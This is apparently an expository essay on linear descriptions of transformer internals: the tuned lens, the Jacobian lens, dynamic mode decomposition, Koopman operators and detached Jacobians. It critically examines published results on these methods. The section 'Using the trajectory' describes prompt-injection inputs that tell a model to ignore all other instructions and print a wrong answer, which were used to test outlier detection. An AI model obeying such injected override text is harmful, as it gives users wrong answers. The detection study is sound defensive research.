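The translator's second coordinate has no effect on its loss, so training leaves it at its starting value. The rank-one map explains 99% of the state's variance but gives each word a probability of 50%. Real final matrices rarely map a direction exactly to zero, but the same trade-off arises whenever a high-variance direction has little effect on the output. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) starts from a rank-limited map of this kind, fitted to the state by squared error. The map's rank is 1% of the state's width, or 16 for a model with 1,600 coordinates. Those 16 directions explain the most variance,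 but they may not be the ones that matter for the output.

A full-rank map can keep every coordinate, but squared error can still be the wrong measure, because errors of the same size can change the output probabilities by very different amounts. If the difference between the two words' scores is 10 and a map predicts 9, the top word's probability barely changes, from 99.995% to 99.988%. If the difference is 0.5 and the map predicts −0.5, that word's probability falls from 62% to 38%, and the other word becomes the top word.

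The tuned lens doesn't determine the scale of its translator, because doubling both A_l and b_l doubles the translated vector and the final normalisation cancels the doubling. The size of A_l therefore depends on the initialisation and regularisation used in training, so we can't use it to measure how much the later layers stretch a state.

### A forecast of the remaining layers

A translator replaces all the layers after layer l with one affine step. It uses only the token's own state, so it can account for what attention later brings from other tokens only as far as that state predicts it. Suppose the same state occurs in two equally common contexts, and the model ends up giving Lima 90% in one and 10% in the other. The average KL divergence is lowest when the lens gives Lima 50%, although the model doesn't give it 50% in either context. The tuned lens is therefore trained to predict the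 model's final output, and it can do this well at a layer where the model has not yet computed anything like an answer.

A translator may decode an output before the model has computed it, for example by using a cue that the model does not use. Suppose a late attention layer will copy a name from an earlier token, and the current state contains a coordinate r that correlates with the name but that no later layer uses. The translator will learn to use r and will decode the name before the model has copied it.

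The translator may instead use the same evidence as the model but finish the calculation sooner. In the two-number model of the Machu Picchu question, the state after the first block contains evidence for Peru (p = 1) and none for Lima (c = 0), and the second block adds p to c. A translator can do that addition with a single matrix entry, so it decodes Lima while c is still zero.

Similar doubts apply to probes, small classifiers trained to test whether a layer contains information such as a word's grammatical role. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about what one can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

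Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to the average. When they removed the same directions from the model itself, at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

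The second test checked whether changing a state moved the lens's probabilities and the model's in the same direction, rather than comparing the sizes of the changes. In Pythia 160M, the test replaced the state's components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from another, randomly chosen text. Agreement was better at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

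These results are good evidence that the translator doesn't rely on cues the model doesn't use. If it did, removing r would change the lens's output but not the model's. However, the results can't rule out that the translator computes the answer before the model does. In the Machu Picchu example, removing the evidence for Peru makes Lima disappear from both outputs, so the translator passes both tests even though the model hasn't yet retrieved the capital.

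### Using the trajectory

A forecast can still help detect unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added sentence telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer they recorded the decoded log probability of each possible answer. They then passed these trajectories to standard outlier detectors fitted only on normal prompts.

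The table gives results for one of the two detectors. Each score is the probability that a random attacked prompt looks more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline measures how far the middle layer's state is from normal states, without decoding anything.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
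| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline was perfect on the same five. The tuned lens beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge. Every attack used the same wording apart from the wrong answer, so the detectors may also have responded to any odd extra sentence. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the normal prompts would test this.

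Belrose and colleagues also used trajectories to measure how hard a question is for the model, by counting the layers until the top prediction stops changing. On all 11 tasks with reported results, the model tended to learn late-settling questions later in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, two of the correlations were negative. However, settling depth is the layer from which a lens can predict the model's answer, and the model may reach that answer later.

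A trajectory can also move away from the correct answer as it approaches the model's final output. Using the logit lens, Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contains examples with wrong answers, predictions from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final ones. Belrose and colleagues found the same in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work.

### The Jacobian lens

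Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure the effect of a state on the output instead of training a map to predict the output. If we change token t's state at layer l slightly, the final states of that token and all later ones change too. To first order, the change at token t′ is the original change multiplied by a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average these Jacobians over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

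J_l = average of ∂h_t′(L) / ∂h_t(l)

The Jacobian lens is softmax( W · norm( J_l h(l) ) ). The logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main test model, J_l maps to the state before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the decoded words noisier.

The coordinate r from the copying example gets no weight in J_l, because changing it has no effect on later layers. A Jacobian from a single passage can still finish the model's computation early. In the Machu Picchu example, the derivative of the final c with respect to p is 1, so a Jacobian from that question alone also takes Peru to Lima. Averaging over many passages weakens this mapping, because evidence for Peru raises the probability of Lima mainly where the text asks for a capital. If one passage in fifty does so, the average derivative is only 0.02. In the other passages,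 the same evidence presumably makes the model more likely to write Peru and related words, so the lens decodes those instead.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step, including a question whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate step is Mars. Through successive layers, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the network's depth onwards, with Mars only at lower ranks. Their explanation is that the tuned lens predicts early what kind of token is coming, then outputs the most likely token of that kind. An affine map can do this because the effects of different directions on a token's score add up. If one direction raises the scores of all colours and another raises the scores of everything related to Mars, both raise the score of "red".

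On all six sets of such prompts, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate concept most reliably. The tuned lens did worse overall than even the logit lens, and it found almost nothing on two of the sets. In those two sets, the lenses decoded a position where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a good prediction of the output need not contain the concept. In the questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned or logit lens's direction. However, the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the network.

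These comparisons show that the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding intermediate steps. They are weaker evidence of when the model reaches its answer, because an early "red" could mean that the lens finished the calculation or that the model already had. Replacing Mars with another planet after 38% depth would distinguish these explanations, since the answer should still change if the model hasn't reached it yet. Gurnee and colleagues changed answers by swapping intermediate concepts, which favours the first explanation. But where they report the depth, they made the swaps throughout the middle of the network, so their results don't show when the model reached its answer.

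They also found that the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect in the first third of the network. Without b_l, the tuned lens's predictions there are nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes from the constant b_l. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input there, which slightly overstates the result, because its predictions still depend on the state as well as b_l.

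Gurnee and colleagues approximated residual stream states by combinations of at most about 25 Jacobian-lens directions with non-negative weights, which never accounted for more than 10% of the states' variance. They then split the vector for a concept, such as a sport, into a part along these directions, with 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. They had chosen the directions for their effect on words, so a large difference is unsurprising. Even so, a linear model of the trajectory could have an R² above 0.9 and miss most of what determines the next word.

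The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it has a direction only for concepts that fit in a single token. Averaging the Jacobian across contexts also hides any effect that is positive in some contexts and negative in others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) addresses this by sorting each layer's states into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately for each cluster.

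### A test on image patches

In many models that take images, a small trained network converts image patches into vectors, and a language model processes these as if they were tokens. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) applied lenses to these visual tokens in *LATENTLENS* and used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five words fitted the patch. They trained translators on about 1.15 million visual tokens for four combinations of language model and image model. Their own method compares the visual token's state with stored states of words in captions and finds the most similar ones, without using a linear map.

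| Language model | Image model | Nearest caption words | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | CLIP | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | SigLIP | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | DINOv2 | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | SigLIP | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The tuned lens helped slightly in one case and did worse in the other three. With OLMo-7B and CLIP, its score rose in the early layers but fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in the late ones.

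The training target probably explains part of this. Krojer and colleagues trained these models only on the caption tokens, so the output at an image position was never trained to describe the patch. A translator that matches this output perfectly can still produce irrelevant words. The late drop is odd because the identity should already be close to the best translator near the end of the network. Unstable training could also cause the drop, and comparing the KL divergence before and after training would help check this.

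### Chaining translators

One might hope to build the direct map from a middle layer to the end by multiplying the maps between neighbouring layers. This works if each layer is exactly affine. For least-squares maps in general, it doesn't. Let x, y and z be a token's centred states at three successive layers, let A₁ be the fitted map from x to y, and let A₂ be the one from y to z. Then

z = A₂ y + e

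where the error e is uncorrelated with y. Substituting this into the formula for the best map from x to z gives

direct map = A₂A₁ + (the best linear prediction of e from x)

The chain equals the direct map only if e is also uncorrelated with x, and the fit doesn't guarantee that. For example, suppose x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The first block turns them into 1, −2, 2 and −1, and the second block turns them back. The correlation between x and y is zero, so both fitted slopes are zero and the chain always predicts zero. The direct map is the identity and makes no errors. On the data used for fitting, the direct map always does at least as well as the chain, because the chain is one of the linear maps that the direct fit chooses from.

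Each tuned-lens translator maps its layer's residual stream directly to the final layer's format, so the translators don't form a chain. Applying one layer's translator and then the inverse of the next layer's would give an estimated step between the two layers, but this step and its eigenvalues would depend partly on arbitrary results of training. The training loss doesn't determine a translator's scale, and it only weakly constrains the translator's effect on directions that the final matrix barely uses.

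Yom Din and colleagues alternated real blocks with linear jumps in a 24-layer GPT-2. Some of these schedules predicted the model's top token better than a single linear jump to the final layer. This comes close to testing a chain of linear maps, but the real blocks in between recompute part of what the maps miss, so the result doesn't show how well a purely linear chain would work.

They chose among schedules by multiplying the R² values of the jumps. For a chain of one-dimensional linear maps, this product equals the R² of the whole chain if each step's error is independent of everything before it. An R² of 0.99 at each of 32 layers would then give 0.72 for the whole chain. If successive steps err in the same direction, the chain's R² is lower.

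## One low-rank linear model for the whole depth

The linear maps so far each belonged to one layer or one pair of layers. A much simpler model uses the same matrix A at every step:

h(l+1) ≈ A h(l)

Using the same linear map at every layer would make the trajectory an autonomous linear system, with one set of eigenvalues for the whole network. It would also severely restrict the linear model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 separate maps contain 537 million entries, while one shared map contains 17 million. If the shared map has rank 100, it has only about 0.8 million free parameters.

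### Three meanings of "low rank"

"Low rank" can describe the states, the operator or the updates. States are low-rank if they lie close to a subspace with few dimensions. An operator is low-rank if it has few large singular values, so that its output depends on only a few directions of its input. Updates are low-rank if the vectors that a block adds to different tokens lie close to a small subspace. Three simple blocks, acting on states with 100 coordinates, show how these properties come apart:

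| What the block does | Dimensions of the incoming states | Rank of the operator | Dimensions of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every state unchanged (states lie in a plane) | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Adds the first coordinate to the second | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Keeps the first coordinate and erases the rest | 100 | 1 | 99 |

Fernando and Guitchounts pooled the last-token states of Llama 3.1 8B from all depths and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Fewer directions accounted for the same share of variance in later layers than in early ones. They also trained a network to compress each state to two numbers and reconstruct it. In this two-number space, the average path curved at first and then straightened. But the encoder is nonlinear, so the two numbers describe a curved surface rather than a plane. A single path of 64 states also spans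 at most 64 of the 4,096 dimensions, whatever the model does. It would be more informative to test whether different texts share the same few directions.

Token paths can be straight even when the operator that produces them has full rank. According to *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), training makes token paths straighter. On a score where lower means straighter, trained models averaged 4.25, compared with 6.54 at initialisation. Most paths also grew exponentially with depth after training. The full-rank rule h(l+1) = 1.05 h(l) would produce both patterns from any starting vector.

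Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, builds a matrix that almost exactly reproduces a model's output for one input sequence, and finds that this matrix has few strong directions. The matrix covers the whole network and changes with the input, so it differs from a matrix shared by all layers.

Jacobs and colleagues scaled every state in the largest DINOv2 vision model to length one, then measured the updates. The effective rank of these updates fell steadily with depth, to about six in the last layers, and the updates of different image patches became more aligned. These results describe only changes in direction, because the scaling removes changes in length.

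### A rank limit removes the residual connection

Like Yoo's rank-64 maps, a rank-100 operator can't copy a state with 2,048 coordinates. It sends 1,948 directions to zero, so it is far from the identity there and erases whatever the residual stream stores in them, including low-variance components that the output may depend on.

The error can be large even when the states are nearly low-dimensional. If 1% of a state's squared length lies outside the subspace, the operator's prediction omits a vector one tenth as long as the state, even if the block leaves the state unchanged.

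A different model applies the rank limit only to the update:

h(l+1) ≈ h(l) + B h(l), with B of rank 100

This model leaves at least 1,948 dimensions of the state space unchanged. Without a rank limit the two models are equivalent, but with the limit they are different hypotheses. The first model can have a small error only if the next states lie close to a 100-dimensional subspace. The second can have a small error even when the states fill the whole space, as long as a few directions determine most of the update.

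### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which Peter Schmid introduced in 2010 for data from fluid flows, fits the first model. It takes pairs of successive states and puts each state in a column of a matrix X and its successor in the same column of a matrix Y. The matrices include pairs from every depth, so the fit yields one operator for all depths.

The next step is the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. DMD keeps the r largest singular values and the matching columns U_r and V_r, which selects the r directions that hold most of the states' squared length. In those r coordinates, the best linear rule is the r × r matrix

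Ã = U_rᵀ Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹

Each eigenvalue λ_j of Ã, with eigenvector w_j, has a mode φ_j = Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹ w_j, which is a direction in the full space. The model then writes a path as a sum of modes,

h(l) ≈ Σ b_j λ_j^l φ_j

where b_j is the amount of mode j in the starting state. A mode with λ = 0.99 keeps 74% of its size after 30 layers, and one with λ = 0.9 keeps 4%. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. A pair with an angle of 12 degrees completes one turn in 30 layers.

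The four states from the first section, (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), show how a rank limit can hide rotation. Each state's update was the state rotated by 90 degrees and shrunk to a fifth of its length. DMD at rank two recovers the eigenvalues 1 ± 0.2i, so states grow by 2% and turn by 11.3 degrees at each step. At rank one, DMD keeps only the direction of (4, 3). It correctly predicts that the token at (4, 3) moves to (3.4, 3.8), and its R² over all four tokens is 0.96. But its one nonzero eigenvalue is exactly 1, which suggests that nothing rotates. If we apply the rank-one model again, it returns (3.4, 3.8), while the true next state is (2.64, 4.48).

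### The Koopman operator

Papers that use DMD often present it as an approximation to the Koopman operator, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. This operator describes a nonlinear rule F by following functions of the state instead of the state itself. It takes a function g to a new function that gives the value of g one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F isn't, because advancing the sum of two functions gives the same result as advancing each and then adding them. The drawback is that K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

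Sometimes a few functions are enough. Suppose a state has coordinates a and b, and each step replaces a with 0.9a and b with 0.5b + a². No matrix acting on (a, b) can reproduce this for all states. If we add a² as a third quantity, each of the three has a next value that is a linear combination of the present ones:

a → 0.9a, b → 0.5b + a², a² → 0.81a²

The resulting 3 × 3 matrix is exact, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Mathematicians call a set of functions invariant when it gives an exact matrix like this. For most nonlinear rules, nobody knows a finite invariant set that includes the coordinates, so the fitted matrix is only an approximation.

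Ordinary DMD uses only the coordinates of the state, so it is a linear regression with a rank limit. Calling the result a Koopman operator doesn't let it represent nonlinear behaviour. Extended DMD adds functions of those coordinates, such as squares or waves, and kernel DMD adds a large set of them implicitly. Transformers are harder to model this way because each layer has its own rule and therefore its own Koopman operator.

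### A rank-100 operator for each subject

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted rank-100 DMD operators to seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 exam questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark and fitted a separate operator for each subject, so each operator covers all layers but only one topic. They used one vector per prompt and layer, but didn't specify whether it was the last token's state or an average over tokens.

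They measured one-step prediction. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true next state, divided by the length of the true one. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and 2,048 coordinates, it averaged 0.184. Most of the layers did much better than this and a few did much worse:

| Step in Qwen2.5-3B | R² | Implied relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 | 1.02 |
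| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 | about 0.10 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

All seven models had a similar profile, with a median R² per step between 0.987 and 0.998. Kayal and Dashti conclude that a transformer is nearly linear in its interior and strongly nonlinear at both ends.

The reported R² is one minus the squared relative error in predicting the whole next state. It is computed without subtracting the mean, so it compares each prediction with a prediction of zero. A model that always predicted the average next state would therefore also score well if prompts on the same subject have similar states.

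A single matrix can come close to doing this at every layer. The average states at the 36 starting points are 36 vectors in 2,048 dimensions. If they are linearly independent, some matrix of rank 36 maps each average exactly to the next one. The state's position then indicates the layer, so one fixed matrix can behave differently at every depth. For this to work on individual prompts, the averages would have to be far enough apart, because otherwise the matrix would magnify small deviations. Predicting each layer's average directly would be a good baseline for showing how much of the 0.99 depends on the prompt.

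The paper describes no held-out prompts for the error measurement, so the error on new prompts may be higher than the one reported. The operator's rank equals the number of prompts, and each prompt supplies 36 of the 3,600 transitions per subject. A regression on 100 fixed directions would explain only 2.8% of pure noise in that many transitions, but that doesn't rule out overfitting to directions that persist within a prompt. Suppose every prompt had its own random direction that never changed across layers. The operator would copy all 100 directions perfectly, but a new prompt would have only about 5% of its squared length in the subspace they span, giving a relative error of 0.98. Real prompts share many directions, so the true gap between fitted and new prompts is surely much smaller, but measuring it takes new prompts.

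Kayal and Dashti report an identity baseline for five of the subjects. Its average error was 0.245, while DMD's was 0.190, or 22% lower. If the two errors had the same ratio at every layer, the operator would explain about 40% of the update's squared length. Oskin's separate, full-rank maps for each layer of a much smaller model explained at most 55% to 62%.

They report this baseline only as an average over depth. The advantage of 0.055 adds up to about 2 over 36 steps, and the few steps with large changes could account for most of that. Between layers 3 and 33, the identity might do as well as DMD, or better. We would also expect an error of 0.10 there from an operator that copied its 100 directions perfectly and lost the 1% of squared length outside them. The high interior score is therefore compatible with small, thoroughly nonlinear updates.

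Nonlinearity is only one possible explanation for the failure at the first step. A shared operator can also fail at a layer because that layer differs from the others, even if every layer is linear. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, the first layer triples it, and the other 35 layers leave it unchanged. The best shared slope is 1.006, because the later states are larger and more numerous, so the model predicts about 1 after the first layer instead of 3. Missing context is another possible cause, since the first block adds information from other tokens that no function of one token's embedding, linear or nonlinear, can supply.

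To test whether a nonlinear model would help, Kayal and Dashti tried kernel DMD with Gaussian kernels of different widths. The errors ranged from 0.64 to 11.83. Even the best was much worse than assuming no change, which gives 0.245 on the same subjects, and several were worse than predicting zero, which gives 1. These fits failed, so they can't show that nonlinearity is absent. Gaussian kernels build a function out of bumps around the data points, which is an awkward way to copy 2,048 coordinates. A fairer test would add nonlinear functions to the linear model and compare the two models on new prompts.

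The paper's main purpose is to compare subjects. For each one, Kayal and Dashti take the subspace spanned by its 50 strongest modes as a "fingerprint" and measure the angles between these subspaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, 72% of subjects had a nearest neighbour from the same broad category, compared with 24% by chance. Fingerprints from separate halves of the prompts identified the same subject 97% of the time. The category match was only 44% with one mode, and most of the improvement came within the first ten. Topic information is therefore reproducible and spread over many modes. It may not reflect how the layers transform the states, because the principal directions of the states alone might separate the subjects equally well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not make this comparison.

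### One operator or one per layer

Dhor and Chen tested a shared operator more directly, by comparing it with separate operators for each layer on held-out transitions. They replace the state with a list of functions Ψ, made of its main principal coordinates and a set of random waves, and they treat attention's output u as an input:

Ψ(h(l+1)) ≈ A Ψ(h(l)) + B u(l)

The relative errors were:

| Model | One shared operator | One operator per layer | Extra error from sharing |
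|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 | 19% |

Dhor and Chen divide by the shared operator's error, so they report the same gaps as 39%, 22% and 16%. Either way, sharing the operator raises the error a lot in GPT-2 small and rather little in Qwen3-8B-Base. The three models come from three families, so we can't attribute the difference to size. The errors aren't comparable with Kayal and Dashti's 0.184, because they are measured on the functions in Ψ instead of the raw state, and because the linear model receives attention's output.

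The eigenvalues differ more clearly than the errors. Their median change between neighbouring layers was 3.2, 12.0 and 6.1 times the difference between two halves of the same data. Dhor and Chen therefore fit each layer separately and regard the eigenvalues of the shared operator as an artefact of pooling. A shared matrix can predict passably even if its eigenvalues don't match those of any actual layer.

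They also report an encouraging match that I find hard to interpret. After they added the logarithm of the state's length to Ψ, the largest growing eigenvalues in the three models were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, close to the measured per-layer growth factors for length of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. But if a state's length is multiplied by g at every layer, its logarithm increases by a constant, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. The ordinary coordinates are multiplied by g, so they would produce an eigenvalue of g even without the added function. The match may be genuine, but it doesn't show that the new function captured the growth.

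### Eigenvalues over a finite depth

Even an accurate operator's eigenvalues can mislead us about how a vector changes over 32 layers. They describe what happens along each eigenvector, and the eigenvectors need not be at right angles. For example, the operator that maps (x, y) to (0.9x + 5y, 0.8y) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, so every vector eventually shrinks toward zero. But the vector (0, 1) first grows to length 5.1 after one step and 13.5 after six, and after 32 steps it is still 1.7 times its original length. Operators with non-orthogonal eigenvectors are called non-normal, and Dhor and Chen found that their fitted operators were strongly non-normal in all three models.

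They prove that the modes of such an operator can't coincide with the principal directions of the states, so there are two different low-rank descriptions to choose from. In GPT-2 small, Dhor and Chen used a few directions of either kind to predict the state k layers later, and scored each on a scale from 0 (the best possible choice of directions) to 1 (random directions). The principal directions scored 0.48 better than the modes when k was 1 and 0.12 better when k was 9. Their advantage shrank with distance but never reversed.

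The modes were also less useful than principal directions for explaining behaviour. In a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, removing eight principal directions at layer 9 reduced its preference for the correct name by 60%. Removing the eight most influential modes reduced it by 25%, and removing random directions reduced it far less. When Dhor and Chen repeated the selection on new samples, the subspaces of the top 16 modes had an agreement of only 0.29, where 1 means identical. The eigenvalues converge as the amount of data grows, but this doesn't ensure that the same few modes are selected each time.

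Jacobs and colleagues applied rank-ten DMD to the largest DINOv2 model. They fitted separate operators to the class token (which summarises the image), the average of the register tokens (extra tokens that carry no image patch) and the average of the patch tokens. The eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle and close to the positive real axis, with those of the class token nearest to 1. Jacobs and colleagues interpret this as weak contraction and slow changes of direction.

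The eigenvalues' position inside the unit circle is weak evidence for contraction, because they first scaled every state to length one. On a path that never changes length, an eigenvalue well above 1 would soon make the predicted states far too long, so the fit tends to avoid it. They don't report the prediction error for these operators. Averaging also removes much of the motion. If 256 patches moved in independent directions, their average would move only a sixteenth as far as each patch. As the formulas are written, each fit uses a single path. Without the rank limit, a matrix can exactly reproduce any path whose states before the last are linearly independent, even a path of random vectors.

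### From one step to the whole path

One-step prediction starts from the true state at every layer. This hands the model everything that attention and the nonlinear parts of the earlier layers have already computed. A rollout starts from one true state and then uses only its own predictions. If ε(l) is the one-step error at layer l, the rollout's total error e follows

e(l+1) = A e(l) + ε(l)

Old errors pass through A along with the state, and each layer adds a new one. Suppose each step adds an error of 5% of the state's length and the state keeps the same length for 30 steps. The result depends on the directions of the errors and on whether A shrinks or magnifies them:

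| What A does to earlier errors | Total if errors are independent | Total if errors align |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 5% per step | 16% | 79% |
| Preserves them | 27% | 150% |
| Magnifies them by 5% per step | 66% | 332% |

The squares of independent errors add, which gives 5% × √30 ≈ 27% in the middle row, while aligned errors add linearly. Alignment is plausible with a shared operator because neighbouring layers act on similar states and may differ from the shared matrix in similar ways.

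One-step errors can also cancel by the last layer. Suppose 15 layers each multiply a number by 1.03 and the next 15 each multiply it by 0.97, while the linear model leaves it unchanged. Every one-step error is about 3%, but the rollout is off by 36% after 15 layers and by only about 1% after 30. A rollout therefore needs a score at every layer.

Kayal and Dashti report only one-step errors. If A preserves the size of earlier errors, an error of 10% per step would add up over 30 interior layers to 55% if the errors are independent and 300% if they are aligned. A rollout from the embedding would fail immediately, because the first prediction is slightly worse than predicting zero. A useful rollout would have to start a few layers in.

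Starting at a later layer also means the state already includes context from other tokens. A model that starts from the embedding and receives no input from attention would predict the same path for "bank" in every sentence.

Fernando and Guitchounts tested how Llama 3.1 8B responds to displaced states. Using one prompt, they moved the state to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components and followed it through the next 12 half-blocks. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned closer to the original path than those displaced at layer 0 or 31. If the middle layers do correct errors, a good model of them should too, which would keep its rollouts from drifting. But they rebuilt each displaced state from two coordinates and the overall mean, which removed nearly everything specific to the prompt. This disturbance is much larger than a 5% error and in different directions.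 They also followed the states only in a plane, so the test can't show errors in the other 4,094 dimensions.

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati and colleagues treat the remaining error as random and model the path as a linear map plus noise. The network is deterministic, so the noise stands for whatever the map misses. Such a model can describe a large collection of paths well and still predict individual ones badly. Suppose the linear map explains half of the variance at some layer and the noise supplies the other half. The simulated states then have the same spread as the real ones. But for a given token, a simulated state is a worse guess than the linear prediction alone, with an R² of 0 instead of 0.5, because the added noise is unrelated to the part that the map missed.

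A practical test is to put the linear operator into the network and measure how much performance drops. *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2024) used DMD to represent layers as linear operations. Aswani and Jabari (2026) have since applied the idea to vision transformers. According to Kayal and Dashti, they test whether a low-rank linear operator can replace a run of blocks. This is more demanding than one-step prediction, because the operator has to reproduce the combined effect of several blocks without seeing the true states between them, and later layers have to use its output.

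Standard DMD fits A by minimising one-step error. Training on this kind of error alone was not enough for the repeated blocks of Jacobs and colleagues, even though they were far more flexible than any matrix. Fitting A to minimise the error of whole rollouts is an alternative, but it turns a simple regression into a nonlinear optimisation, because the prediction after 30 steps depends on A³⁰.

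## Linearising a layer around a single input

The operators in the previous section came from fitting many states at once, whereas a Jacobian needs only one input. If we change a block's input h by a small vector δ, the output changes by approximately Jδ. Entry (i, j) of the matrix J is the derivative of output coordinate i with respect to input coordinate j. For a residual block, h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)), this gives

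J = I + R

where I is the identity and R is the Jacobian of the update. J describes the block well close to h and possibly nowhere else. A fitted map, as the earlier x³ example showed, can have the wrong slope at every input.

A third matrix, the detached Jacobian, is also called a "linear map". All three can be compared in one dimension using Swish, a function in the feed-forward parts of many models. Swish multiplies its input x by a gate, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is near 1 for large positive inputs and near 0 for large negative ones. If the inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, equally often, the fitted line has slope 0.5 and a constant of 0.40. The Jacobian at x = 2 is the slope of the curve there. The detached Jacobian is the value of the gate at x = 2, treated as a constant.

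| Linear map at x = 2 | Slope | Output at 2 (true value 1.76) | Change from 2 to 2.1 (true value 0.109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.050 |
| Jacobian times input | 1.09 | 2.18 | 0.109 |
| Detached Jacobian times input | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.088 |

The Jacobian predicts only the change in the output, whereas the detached Jacobian predicts only the output itself. At x = −2 they have opposite signs, since the Jacobian is the slope of the curve (−0.09) and the detached Jacobian is the gate (0.12).

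### A linear copy that is exact for one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, builds the detached Jacobian of a whole language model. He freezes the gates, the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation at the values they take for one text. What remains is linear in the token embeddings x_i, so the output is a sum with one matrix per token:

y = Σ J⁺_i x_i

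In double precision, this sum matched the model's output to about 1 part in 10¹³. In an earlier version of the work, Golden reported errors of about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. The error grows as precision falls, so the mismatch is just rounding. The method works only for layers without constant terms, as in many open models.

Applying a layer's ordinary Jacobian to the input doesn't always give the layer's output. For example, a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Scaling the vector by any positive number doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian at (3, 4) maps (3, 4) to zero. If we instead freeze the divisor at 5, the map is the identity divided by 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8).

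However nonlinear a function is, some matrix will reproduce its output exactly at any single nonzero input. For example, x² is x times x, so multiplying by 3 gives the correct value at x = 3, but at x = 4 the multiplier must be 4. A linear function would use the same matrix for every input, and Golden says that his matrix becomes extremely different a short distance away. Arcadia Science (2025) explains that ReLU networks without constant terms are piecewise linear, and that their ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output exactly, so one matrix works over a whole region of inputs. Golden instead calls transformers "pointwise" linear.

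The matrix also depends on what we freeze. Suppose an output is the product ab, with a = 2 and b = 3. Freezing a gives the coefficients (0, 2) on (a, b), and freezing b gives (3, 0). Both reproduce the output of 6, but the first attributes it entirely to b and the second entirely to a. The ordinary Jacobian, (3, 2), gives 12. The feed-forward part in Llama multiplies two factors that both depend on the state, and Golden freezes one of them. Freezing the attention weights similarly hides any influence that a token has by changing those weights.

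Golden uses the stable rank to measure how few strong directions these matrices have. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, though later tokens had higher values.

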